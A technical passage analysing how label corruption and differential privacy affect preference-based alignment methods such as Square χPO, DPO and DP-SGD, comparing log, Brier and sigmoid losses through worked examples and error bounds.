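Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and the labels on a pair split evenly, however many the developer collects. If every bad label favours the first response, 47.4% of people prefer that response. If every bad label favours the second, 52.6% do. Both cases produce the same data, so no loss function and no amount of data can show which response most people prefer.

A policy that has to choose between these two responses will therefore lose some reward. The true margin is 0.105 in one direction or the other, so the safest policy gives each response half the time and loses 0.053 in either case. In general, this unavoidable loss is $\frac12\ln\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}$, which is close to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. A method can at best keep its loss near that level.

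### What a bounded loss limits

Because the Brier score never exceeds 1, changing one label in twenty can move a model's average score by at most 0.05. The log loss is unbounded, so changing the same few labels can make a bad model score better than the correct one.

Suppose a developer compares two models. On half the pairs, the true margin is 10, so people almost always choose the first response. On the other half, 70% of people choose it. One model predicts all these probabilities correctly. The other predicts 90% on the first half and 35% on the second, so it gets the majority preference wrong on the second half. Corruption affects 5% of the labels. The corrupted labels always favour the second response on the first half of the pairs and look like clean labels on the other half.

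| Loss | Model | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Correct | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.555 |
| Log loss | Rival | 0.215 | 0.864 | 0.540 |
| Brier score | Correct | 0.050 | 0.210 | 0.130 |
| Brier score | Rival | 0.050 | 0.333 | 0.191 |

The rival has the lower log loss because each bad label on a pair with a margin of 10 adds 10 to the correct model's total, and together these outweigh the rival's errors on the other half. Under the Brier score, the same label adds only 1, and the correct model has a much lower loss. The correct model would also have the lower log loss if the true margin on the first half were 4 instead of 10.

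The Brier score's boundedness is enough to give a rough guarantee. With unlimited data, the bad labels can contribute at most $\alpha$ to the advantage that the model with the lowest average Brier score on the corrupted labels has over the correct model. Its average score on clean labels is therefore at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ above the correct model's. That excess is the mean squared error in the predicted probabilities, so the root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, which is close to $\sqrt\alpha$ for small $\alpha$ and about 23 percentage points at $\alpha=0.05$.

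### From $\sqrt\alpha$ to $\alpha$

The original analysis of Square χPO has the same square root. Without privacy, Zhou and colleagues bounded the suboptimality gap by

$$\kappa\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt\alpha\right),$$

with the same $\kappa$ as in the privacy bound. Their proof contains a product of two quantities, the model's error on a pair and the shift that corruption causes in that pair's label. They replaced the first with its largest possible value, which throws away the fact that a good model has small errors. They suspected that the result could be improved, and said in the paper that they expected $\alpha^2$ in place of $\alpha$ in the squared error.

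Weng and colleagues proved this without changing the algorithm. Their lemma codes the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, so the mean clean label is $h^*=2p-1$. The argument without privacy has four steps:

1. The mean corrupted label is $F=(1-\alpha)h^*+\alpha b'$, where $b'$ is the mean bad label. Both $h^*$ and $b'$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, so $F$ differs from $h^*$ by at most $2\alpha$ on every pair.
2. Least squares on the corrupted labels estimates $F$. The model class may not contain $F$, but it contains $h^*$, which is nearly as good. The corruption has become misspecification, a small mismatch between the data and the best available model.
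3. A known result on least squares says that a mismatch of at most $2\alpha$ adds a term of order $\alpha^2$ to the squared distance between the fitted model $\hat h$ and $F$.
4. Since $\hat h$ is close to $F$ and $F$ is close to $h^*$, the inequality $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$ bounds the distance from $\hat h$ to $h^*$.

For a finite class $\mathcal H$ of candidate models, the result is

$$\text{average of }(\hat h-h^*)^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{n}+\alpha^2.$$

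With unlimited data, the fitted model is at least as close to $F$ as $h^*$ is, so it lies within $2\alpha$ of $F$ and within $4\alpha$ of $h^*$. The typical error in probability is therefore at most $2\alpha$, or 10 percentage points at $\alpha=0.05$, compared with 23 from the rough argument.

The bound on the suboptimality gap improves in the same way, with $\alpha$ replacing $\sqrt\alpha$. In the most favourable case, with rewards between 0 and 1, implicit reward differences of at most 1 and perfect coverage, $\kappa$ is $e^2\approx7.4$. Ignoring constants the theorems do not specify, 5% corruption contributes 1.65 to the old bound and 0.37 to the new one. The gap cannot exceed 1 in this case, so the old bound is uninformative at 5% corruption. It is useful only below 1.8%, while the new one is useful up to 13.5%.

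More data helps only until the $\alpha$ term dominates. With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, the two terms are equal at about 6,700 labels for $\alpha=0.05$ and about 168,000 for $\alpha=0.01$. Beyond these counts, a developer gains more from finding and removing bad labels than from collecting new ones.

The evenly split pair shows why the order $\alpha$ cannot be improved. Weng and colleagues rely on *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhou and Zhang, 2024) for the full lower bound, which also covers privacy. The upper and lower bounds match in $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and $n$ but not in $\kappa$, which is often the largest factor.

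For the objective that includes the KL penalty, Weng and colleagues also state a faster bound, in which the corruption term is $\alpha^2/(\beta T)$ for $T$ records. The term should be $\alpha^2/\beta$, because the corruption part of the squared error in their lemma doesn't shrink with more data. The printed bound would make corruption harmless once the dataset is large enough, which the evenly split pair rules out. The corrected term is still smaller than $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$.

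### Corruption before and after randomisation

When people also randomise their labels for privacy, the damage from corruption depends on whether it happens before or after randomisation. A spammer who votes dishonestly through an unmodified app corrupts the label before the app randomises it. Someone who hacks the app or sends reports straight to the server corrupts it afterwards.

Suppose people are evenly split on a pair of responses, $\varepsilon=0.5$, and 5% of votes come from bots that always favour the first response. If the app randomises the bots' votes like everyone else's, 62% of the bots' reports favour the first response. This makes the overall share 50.6%, and correcting for randomised response gives an estimate of 52.5%. If the bots skip the randomiser, all their reports favour the first response, so the overall share is 52.5% and the corrected estimate is 60.2%.

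Randomisation shrinks every honest preference by a factor of $c(\varepsilon)$, and the learner multiplies the reports by $c(\varepsilon)$ to compensate. Corruption introduced before randomisation goes through both steps and ends up at its original size, but corruption introduced afterwards is only multiplied. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, a bot that skips the randomiser therefore has about four times the influence of one that uses it.

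The lemma needs only one change to cover both orders. Its first term gains a factor of $c(\varepsilon)^2$, and the largest shift in the mean of the rescaled labels is $2\alpha$ if corruption comes first and $2c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ if it comes second. The gap for Square χPO is therefore at most of order

$$\kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\alpha\right)\quad\text{or}\quad\kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+c(\varepsilon)\alpha\right).$$

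The table gives the corruption term for $\alpha=0.05$, before multiplication by $\kappa$, alongside the terms in the original analysis.

| $\varepsilon$ | Corruption first, $\alpha$ | Corruption second, $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ | Corruption first, original $\sqrt\alpha$ | Corruption second, original $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\alpha}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
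| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, if 5% of reports bypass the randomiser, they can move an estimated probability by up to 100 percentage points, enough to make the labels worthless. Stronger privacy for honest users makes this attack more powerful. Zhou and colleagues note that the two bounds add if corruption happens both before and after randomisation. The original analysis had already found that corruption after randomisation was worse, but only by comparing upper bounds. According to Weng and colleagues, the lower bounds of Zhou and Zhang show that the difference is real.

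Square χPO uses the same loss in both cases, and that loss does not contain $\alpha$. Weng and colleagues therefore call the method adaptive, meaning that a developer need not know the corruption rate or the order. But their proof sets $\beta$ in proportion to the total estimation error, which includes $\alpha$ or $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$. A developer who knows neither the rate nor the order would have to tune $\beta$ some other way.

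SquareXPO extends the guarantee to labels that arrive in rounds. Its gap in the penalised objective contains the same $\alpha$ or $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$, so further rounds do not remove the effect of corruption. Weng and colleagues note that the proof still holds if the distribution of bad labels in one round depends on earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore covers a spammer who watches how the model responds and changes tactics, as long as the bad labels are still chosen at random.

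### The missing result for log loss

Weng and colleagues prove no results for log loss under Huber corruption. They explain that the effect of corruption is easy to control with squared loss because squared loss is bounded, whereas log loss is unbounded. They call a guarantee for log loss an interesting open question because developers use this loss so widely.

The paper's objection that log loss is unbounded does not apply to some forms of it, including the one in the paper's own Priv-χPO. That method clips the margins to $[-2R, 2R]$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=1$, the ordinary log loss on a clipped margin cannot exceed 2.13. The noise-aware log loss also cannot exceed $\log(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 0.97 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Nor does an unbounded loss rule out a guarantee. IPO's squared loss on the margin is unbounded, but corruption can move its best-fitting margin,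 $t(2p-1)$, by at most $2\alpha t$ if the model can fit each pair separately.

A calculation for unlimited data suggests what a guarantee for log loss might look like. Minimising the average log loss on corrupted labels is the same as minimising the average KL divergence from the corrupted probabilities to the model's predictions. For the correct model, this divergence is at most $\alpha^2/(p(1-p))$ on each pair. A KL divergence between two such probabilities is also at least twice their squared difference. If $v$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs, the typical error of the fitted model is therefore at most

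$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2v}}\right).$$

This is $2.6\alpha$ if true margins never exceed 1 and $6.3\alpha$ if they never exceed 4, compared with $2\alpha$ for squared loss whatever the margins. For margins up to 10 it is about $106\alpha$, which is too large to be useful. The earlier example with the rival model shows how such a failure can happen. So the error under log loss may also be proportional to $\alpha$, but with a factor that grows quickly with the largest true margin. This argument does not prove the result for finite datasets, because a proof would also have to control chance fluctuations, which a few records with very high log loss could make large.

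### Rankings without a known flip rate

Symmetric losses, for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is constant, protect the ranking of responses even when the developer does not know the flip rate. With flips at rate $\eta$, the average loss on a pair whose clean label gives a margin $m$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(m)+\eta\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell(m)+\eta\,\big[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)\big].$$

Nishimori and colleagues prove that, when the bracket is constant, a reward model with a lower average symmetric loss than another on clean labels also has a lower one on noisy labels. This holds for any two models, not only when one of them is the best, so a developer can also use noisy held-out labels to choose between them.

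The next table shows the bracket at three margins. Any change along a row acts as an extra penalty on large margins, weighted by $\eta$.

| Loss | $m=0$ | $m=2$ | $m=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| Squared on the probability | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.995 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Randomly flipped labels add a penalty proportional to the sum of a prediction's losses under the two possible labels. With the logistic loss, this sum grows without limit as predictions become more confident, so confident models look worse than they should. The Brier score is approximately symmetric because its sum varies by at most 0.5. At a flip rate of 0.2, it still ranks two models correctly if their scores on clean labels differ by more than about 0.17. That is a large difference, since a model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of only 0.25.

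The second guarantee concerns ranking. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it on a pair of responses always puts the majority's choice ahead. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks all responses correctly if it reaches the lowest possible average of such a loss and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. The logistic loss is also classification-calibrated, and flipping labels at a rate below one half never changes the majority, so the benefit of symmetry may not be obvious.

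The logistic and sigmoid losses differ in whether a single set of scores can approach the lowest possible loss on every pair. With noisy labels and the logistic loss, it usually can't, because the best margins for A over B and B over C don't sum to the best margin for A over C. With the sigmoid loss, multiplying the true scores by a large enough number brings the loss as close to the minimum as desired.

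In the earlier example with four responses, the logistic loss on noisy labels ranked B above A because annotators had never compared the two. The sigmoid loss could not have ordered them without such comparisons. If annotators had compared A and B, but only rarely, minimising the sigmoid loss would have put A first, while the logistic loss would still have put B first.

Nishimori and colleagues also state the first guarantee for error rates that differ between pairs where the first-listed response is better and pairs where the second is, but it can fail if the two kinds of pair differ in content. Suppose the second-listed response is better in 60% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 40% of those pairs and none of the others. One model ranks only the 60% correctly, and another ranks only the remaining 40% correctly. With large margins, their sigmoid losses on clean labels are 0.40 and 0.60,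 so the first model is better. On the noisy labels the losses are 0.64 and 0.36, so the second model appears better. Shuffling the responses after annotation doesn't help, because the errors stay attached to the same pairs. Shuffling them before annotators see them does help if the bias is towards a position on the screen, because every pair then has the same average error rate.

Symmetry gives no special protection against Huber corruption, since the argument needs the same flip rate on every pair. What survives is a property that symmetric losses share with the logistic loss and the Brier score. If the model can fit each pair separately, the majority's choice stays ahead whenever the true majority is larger than

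$$\frac12+\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 52.6% at $\alpha=0.05$. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the pair, with annotators more likely to mislabel two similar responses, and that their guarantee of a better policy applies only with unlimited data.

### Labels that are hard but right

The main objection to bounded losses is that a confidently wrong model learns slowly from correct labels, as already seen with the Brier score. If gradient descent could adjust one margin freely, raising it from $-6$ to 0 on a correct label would take about 7 units of training (steps times learning rate) with the logistic loss, 212 with the Brier score and 415 with the sigmoid loss. Doubling the Brier score's learning rate, to match the logistic loss's gradient near a margin of zero, still leaves it 15 times slower.

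One reply to this objection is that models rarely start with correct labels at a margin of $-6$, since DPO begins with every margin at zero. A correct label reaches $-6$ only if other records have pushed the model strongly the other way. This can happen when most records reward a shortcut, such as length, and a minority of careful labels contradict it. The objection is strongest in this case, because the careful labels are the ones that could correct the model.

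Another reply is that ignoring surprising labels is often reasonable. Suppose the model gives one response a probability of 99.75%, that this confidence is justified, and that 20% of labels are flipped. A label that contradicts the model then has only about a 1% chance of matching the person's real preference. With a flip rate of 1%, the chance rises to about 20%, but the Brier score still gives the label just as little weight. The noise-aware log loss adjusts to the flip rate, but the developer has to supply it.

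Nishimori and colleagues trained a small image model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model and the digit's value as the reward, and tested whether it scored the larger digit higher. With no added flips, accuracy was 89.8% for the logistic loss, 91.2% for the sigmoid loss and 92.2% for the ramp loss, another bounded symmetric loss. The bounded losses did no worse than the logistic loss, but the comparison favours them in two ways. The model trained for 100 passes through the data, which leaves plenty of time for slow learning. The labels were also noisy even without added flips, since under the Bradley-Terry model the smaller digit is labelled as preferred 27% of the time when two digits differ by one.

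Symmetry alone is not enough for good results. The unhinged loss, $1-m$, is symmetric but unbounded, and it reached only 77.7%. Its gradient with respect to $m$ is the same for every record, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly influence training as much as pairs it ranks incorrectly.

### Adversaries who choose their targets

Every guarantee against Huber corruption assumes that the bad labels fall at random, whereas the informed adversary in the earlier example reverses exactly the 2% of labels that concern vaccines. Huber corruption at 2% shifts the label probability by at most 2 percentage points on every pair, so the root-mean-square shift is at most 2 points. The informed adversary can shift it by up to 100 points on 2% of the pairs, so the root-mean-square shift can reach $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 14 points.

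The square root of $\alpha$ therefore returns, and this time better analysis cannot remove it for a flexible model. If only the vaccine records show what people think about vaccines, no method can detect that their labels are reversed. The first step of Weng and colleagues' lemma fails here because it requires the shift to be small on every pair, not just on average.

The known results for stronger adversaries concern linear models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and Zhou and colleagues describe two of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary change the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Its method trains a separate reward model before the policy. Zhou, Wu and Orabona's unified analysis covers both RLHF and DPO and combines a strong adversary with local label privacy. Its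 corruption term is $c(\varepsilon)\sqrt\alpha$, whereas the original analysis of Square χPO had $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\alpha}$ for Huber corruption after randomisation.

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the term for the strong adversary is 0.91. The corresponding term for Huber corruption was 0.45 in the original analysis and is now 0.20. These figures leave out the other factors in each bound, which differ between the papers. Weng and colleagues list guarantees against adaptive corruption for general model classes, such as neural networks, as an open problem.

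## Privacy when the learner holds the raw data

Randomised response makes estimates less accurate because it adds noise to each person's label. A learner trusted with the raw labels can instead add noise once, to a total. Suppose 100,000 people judge the same pair and split about evenly. With local privacy at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the estimated share preferring the first response has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, compared with 0.16 without privacy. A trusted learner can achieve the same $\varepsilon$ by adding random noise of about three votes to the true count, which moves the share by about 0.003 points.

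Noise of three votes is enough because it only has to hide one person, who can change the count by at most 1. This maximum change is called the count's sensitivity. Central privacy can also protect the prompt and responses, which randomising the labels does not protect.

The learner has to choose where to add noise, because a reward model is not a count. If the learner picks a model at random, with probabilities based on each model's total loss, the amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the loss value. If the learner adds noise to the training steps instead, the amount depends on the sensitivity of the gradient. The three losses rank differently on these two sensitivities.

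| Loss | Largest change in value when one record changes | Largest gradient in $m$ | Largest change in gradient when only the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| Squared on the probability | 1 | 8/27, about 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Squared on the margin, $t=1$ | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 |

### Picking a policy at random

The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, gives every candidate a score and then draws one at random, favouring good scores. Zhou and colleagues use it for the central version of Square χPO. With labels $s_i$ coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the total loss of a policy is

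$$L(\pi)=\sum_i\big(2\sigma(m_i)-1-s_i\big)^2,$$

and the algorithm draws a policy with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon L(\pi)/8}$.

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 4, so replacing one record changes $L(\pi)$ by at most 4 and a policy's weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The sum of all the weights, by which the algorithm divides, also changes by at most that factor, so the probability of drawing any given policy changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The algorithm therefore satisfies pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$) for the whole record.

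The draw rarely selects a policy with a much higher total loss than the best one. The probability that its total loss exceeds the lowest by $u$ or more is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\varepsilon u/8}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. With a million policies and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the selected policy's total loss is within 269 of the lowest with probability at least 95%. Over 100,000 records, an excess of 269 corresponds to an error of about 2.6 percentage points in the predicted probabilities, apart from ordinary sampling error.

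With $\kappa$ as in the bound for local privacy and $\zeta$ the probability that the bound fails, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\kappa\left(\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}+\sqrt\alpha\right).$$

Ignoring constants, privacy multiplies the number of records needed by about $1+1/\varepsilon$, which is 3 at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 11 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. With randomised labels, the multipliers are 16.7 and about 400. Corruption at rate $\alpha$ adds a separate term that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, because labels can only be corrupted before the learner adds its randomness.

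The algorithm is hard to run because it needs the total loss of every policy in the class. A million policies and 100,000 records require 100 billion evaluations, and nobody can list every possible setting of a neural network. The guarantee would not automatically extend to an approximate sampler, because the proof concerns the exact distribution. Zhou and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not computationally efficient and offer it as a theoretical benchmark for practical methods.

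### Does log loss rule this out?

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm clips margins to $[-2R,2R]$, as Priv-χPO does, and this bounds the log loss. Yet they say that the squared loss's bounded sensitivity plays a key role here, in contrast to the unbounded log loss. The comparison below is a new calculation from the two formulas, not a published result.

If margins lie in $[-B,B]$, the log loss on one record ranges from $\log(1+e^{-B})$ to $\log(1+e^{B})$, so replacing a record changes the total by at most $B$, which is the sensitivity. For the squared loss in $L(\pi)$, the sensitivity is $4\tanh(B/2)$. Which loss is better depends on how much the average loss rises when the model is wrong, relative to the sensitivity. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because doubling a loss doubles its sensitivity without changing the mechanism. If the true probability is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the average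 squared loss rises by $4(q-p)^2$, and for small errors the average log loss rises by about $(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$. The last three columns divide these increases by the sensitivity and by $(q-p)^2$.

| Largest margin $B$ | Sensitivity, log loss | Sensitivity, squared loss | Signal, log loss at $p=0.5$ | Signal, log loss at $p=0.8$ | Signal, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
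| 4 | 4 | 3.86 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, $B=2$ and log loss has lower sensitivity than squared loss. It also gives a stronger signal on pairs where more than about 74% of people agree. At $B=10$, its signal is stronger only above about 95% agreement, and on evenly split pairs it needs five times as many records as squared loss to overcome the same privacy noise. Squared loss therefore has an advantage when margins can be large, but for small rewards a clipped log loss would do about as well.

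The calculation also shows that the published algorithm adds more randomness than necessary. At $B=2$ the sensitivity is 3.05, not 4, so a developer who sets $\varepsilon=0.5$ gets the stronger protection of $\varepsilon=0.38$.

### Noise in the answer or in the objective

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) describes two methods for convex losses that require less computation. Output perturbation trains the model as usual and then adds noise to the trained parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss before training.

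Output perturbation needs a limit on how far one record can move the minimum. Suppose the learner minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ on the parameters $\theta$, and no record's gradient is longer than $G$. Replacing one of $n$ records then changes the slope of the objective by at most $2G/n$. A convex loss with this penalty curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so the minimum moves by at most

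$$\frac{2G}{n\lambda}.$$

For a linear reward model whose features have length at most $L$, the logistic loss has $G=2L$. With $L=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and 10,000 records, a single record can move the parameters by at most 0.04.

Of the three losses, only the logistic loss is convex and has a bounded slope without any restriction on the parameters. The Brier score has an even smaller maximum slope, but it is not convex. It can have two almost equally low minima far apart, and changing a single record can change which one is lower. Squared loss on the margin is convex, but its slope grows with the size of the margin, so the learner has to restrict the parameters first. If margins stay between $-2$ and $2$ and $t=1$, the size of its slope in $m$ can reach 6, compared with at most 1 for the logistic loss.

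Chowdhury and colleagues used objective perturbation in their 2023 paper to protect labels, treating the prompts and responses as public. They minimise

$$\sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i})+\frac{b}{2}\|\theta\|^2+w^\top\theta,$$

where $b$ is a small positive constant and each entry of $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $L\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)+4\varepsilon}\,/\varepsilon$.

At the minimum, the slope of the objective is zero, so $w$ must cancel the slope of the other terms. Each possible answer $\theta$ therefore corresponds to one value of $w$. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. Flipping the label changes the log loss by $z^\top\theta$, which has slope $z$ at every $\theta$, so the required $w$ shifts by $z$. Since $z$ has length at most $2L$, enough Gaussian noise makes the two values of $w$ almost equally likely, and the observer learns little about the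 label from the answer.

Debiasing relies on the same linear change in the loss when a label flips. Squared loss on the margin also changes linearly, by $4tm$. Its gradient is unbounded, but this does not matter under label-only privacy because a flip always changes the gradient by $4t$.

The guarantee holds only for the exact minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues note that adding a little more noise to the output extends it to approximate solutions, such as those from stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their simulations used SGD on synthetic comparisons with 3 to 10 features. The central method's error fell between those of the non-private and local methods, as the theory predicts.

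### How the cost falls with more data

With $d$ features, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the parameter error by order

$$\frac{L}{\gamma\mu}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\right).$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, and $\mu$ measures how well the data cover their least-covered direction. The second term is the error added by privacy. It falls as $1/n$, so it becomes negligible in a large enough dataset, whereas randomised response multiplies the error by the same factor however many labels there are.

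"Large enough" can mean very large. The next table shows the typical error in the predicted probability, in percentage points. It applies the noise formula to a reward model with 2,000 features, all equally well covered, on pairs where people are about evenly split, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

| Labels | No privacy | Central label privacy | Local label privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
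| 100,000 | 7.1 | 21 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

At 100,000 labels, trusting the learner gains little. At a million, it removes most of the cost of privacy.

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that no method with central label privacy can have an expected squared error below order

$$\frac{d^2}{nL^2}+\frac{d}{n^2(\varepsilon+\delta)^2}.$$

This lower bound matches their upper bound in $n$ and $\varepsilon$, but the two differ by about a factor of $d$, even with good coverage and small rewards. For methods that protect whole records, they cite a lower bound with $d^2$ in place of $d$ in the privacy term, so hiding the text as well reduces accuracy more in high dimensions.

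Ezgi Korkmaz and Jonah Brown-Cohen studied linear rewards under central privacy in *Learning Differentially Private Rewards from Human Feedback* (2024). According to Zhou and colleagues, both they and Chowdhury and colleagues obtain a privacy cost of order

$$\frac{(d\log(1/\delta))^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n\varepsilon}}.$$

This falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, apparently because it does not assume that the data cover every direction. Without that assumption, the privacy noise contributes an error of about $a/\sqrt\lambda$, where $a=\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}/(n\varepsilon)$ and $\lambda$ is the constant that stabilises poorly covered directions. The constant adds about $\sqrt\lambda$. The sum is smallest when $\lambda$ is about $a$, which gives the rate above, about $\sqrt a$.

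For linear rewards, Square χPO's exponential mechanism adds an error of order $\sqrt{d/(n\varepsilon)}$. With 2,000 features and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is about 3.6 times the error that privacy adds in the two linear methods, in exchange for a guarantee without $\delta$. The advantage of Square χPO is that it isn't limited to linear models. Zhou and colleagues say that extending the two linear methods to nonlinear models in the obvious way would leave a gap that no amount of data removes.

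Even with full coverage, the exponential mechanism's privacy error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. The average loss at its output can exceed the minimum by order $1/(n\varepsilon)$, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, this allows a parameter error of order $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$. Objective perturbation instead adds a random linear term to the loss, and a term with slope of order $1/(n\varepsilon)$ moves the minimum by only about that much.

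Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, measure success by reward minus the KL penalty. For a linear reward model that protects whole records, they bound the gap by order

$$\frac1\beta\left(\frac dn+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms, and prove a matching lower bound for $n$ above roughly $d/\varepsilon$. Taken literally, the privacy term drops below the ordinary one after $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, which is only four records at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The hidden constants make the real threshold much higher, because they depend on coverage, and bounded features cannot cover many directions well. By the theorem's own condition on $n$, a model with 2,000 features needs at least 170,000 records before the bound applies with 95% confidence.

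### Noisy sums for least squares

Squared loss on the margin offers a linear model a route that the other losses lack. Let $z_i$ be the feature difference for record $i$, first response minus second, and $s_i=\pm1$ its label. The minimum of $\sum_i(\theta^\top z_i-ts_i)^2$ is

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\sum_i z_iz_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\,t\sum_i s_iz_i.$$

The labels enter only through the second sum, $t\sum_i s_iz_i$, which is a vector of $d$ numbers. Under label-only privacy, the learner can add noise to this sum, publish the noisy version and solve the equation exactly. Flipping one label changes the sum by at most $4Lt$. For this loss, the method is the same as objective perturbation, because adding $w^\top\theta$ to the objective subtracts $w/2$ from the second sum.

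With noisy sums, privacy doesn't depend on whether training reached the exact minimum, and the learner can try any penalty or target $t$ on the published sums without further loss of privacy. The method is barely more accurate than the logistic loss. In the example with 100,000 labels and 2,000 features, the privacy noise in the predicted probability is about 19 percentage points for noisy sums and 20 for logistic objective perturbation. Near an even split, both losses estimate the share of people who prefer a response, and one flipped label changes that estimate by the same amount under either loss.

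Protecting the text as well means adding noise to the first sum, which has about two million separate entries for 2,000 features. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and 100,000 records, the noise can shift the signal strength in some direction by about 4,900. The signal strength in the weakest direction is at most 200, so the inverse is meaningless without a large added penalty. This approach suits models with a few dozen features, or settings where only the labels are private.

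### Clipped and noisy gradients

None of the methods so far works for a full language model. The usual choice there is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. At each step the learner

1. computes a separate gradient $g$ for every record in a random batch;
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, replacing $g$ by $g\cdot\min(1,C/\|g\|)$;
3. adds up the results, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the batch size.

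No record can then contribute more than $C$, regardless of the loss or the network. Each step that uses a record weakens the privacy guarantee somewhat, and an accounting method adds up the effect over all steps.

Clipping removes much of the difference between losses. A record's gradient is the slope of the loss in $m$ times the gradient of $m$ with respect to the parameters. The slope affects only the length and sign of the record's gradient, and clipping limits the length to $C$. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025), which trains with both DPO and PPO, sets $C=0.1$. Suppose the gradient of $m$ has length 10. Under the logistic loss, records at margins of $-6$, $-1$ and 0 would have gradients of length 10, 7 and 5 before clipping, and all three would have length 0.1 afterwards. Under the Brier score, a record at $-1$ has nearly 60 times the influence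 of one at $-6$ before clipping but only about twice as much afterwards, so clipping removes most of the protection against wrong labels on confident pairs.

Clipping also biases the fit. Consider a pair on which 80% of people prefer the first response, and let $C$ be a tenth of the length of the margin's gradient. Labels for the first response push the margin up and labels for the second push it down. Clipping caps every push at the same size, so the majority's labels keep raising the margin until their own gradients become small. The two sides balance at a predicted probability of 97.5% under the logistic loss and 88% under the Brier score, instead of 80%. Squared loss on the margin with $t=1$ gives a margin of 0.99 instead of the correct 0.6, though the target still keeps the margin from exceeding 1. So a proper loss is no longer proper once its gradients are clipped, and the size of the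 error depends on the loss.

If the gradients have a known bound, a large enough $C$ avoids the bias. Cho and Sun get such a bound by freezing the language model and training only a linear layer on its features. The logistic gradient then has norm at most $2L$, so they can set $C$ to match. They argue that DPO has no such bound because its gradient contains $\nabla\pi/\pi$, and $\pi$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is true of neural policies in general, but for a log-linear policy, whose features are fixed, the gradient of DPO's margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features, which has norm at most $2\beta L$. The bound therefore comes from freezing the network, whether one trains a reward model or a policy.

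When clipping isn't active, the choice of loss matters again. A short calculation shows that the Brier score gives a stronger gradient relative to the noise when the predicted probability is between about 18% and 82%, and the logistic loss does outside that range. The Brier score's gradient limit is $2L\times 8/27$, so the learner can add proportionally less noise. On an undecided pair, a record's gradient is 50% of its limit under the logistic loss and 84% under the Brier score, so the noise relative to the gradient is about 1.7 times smaller under the Brier score.

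### Private training of language models

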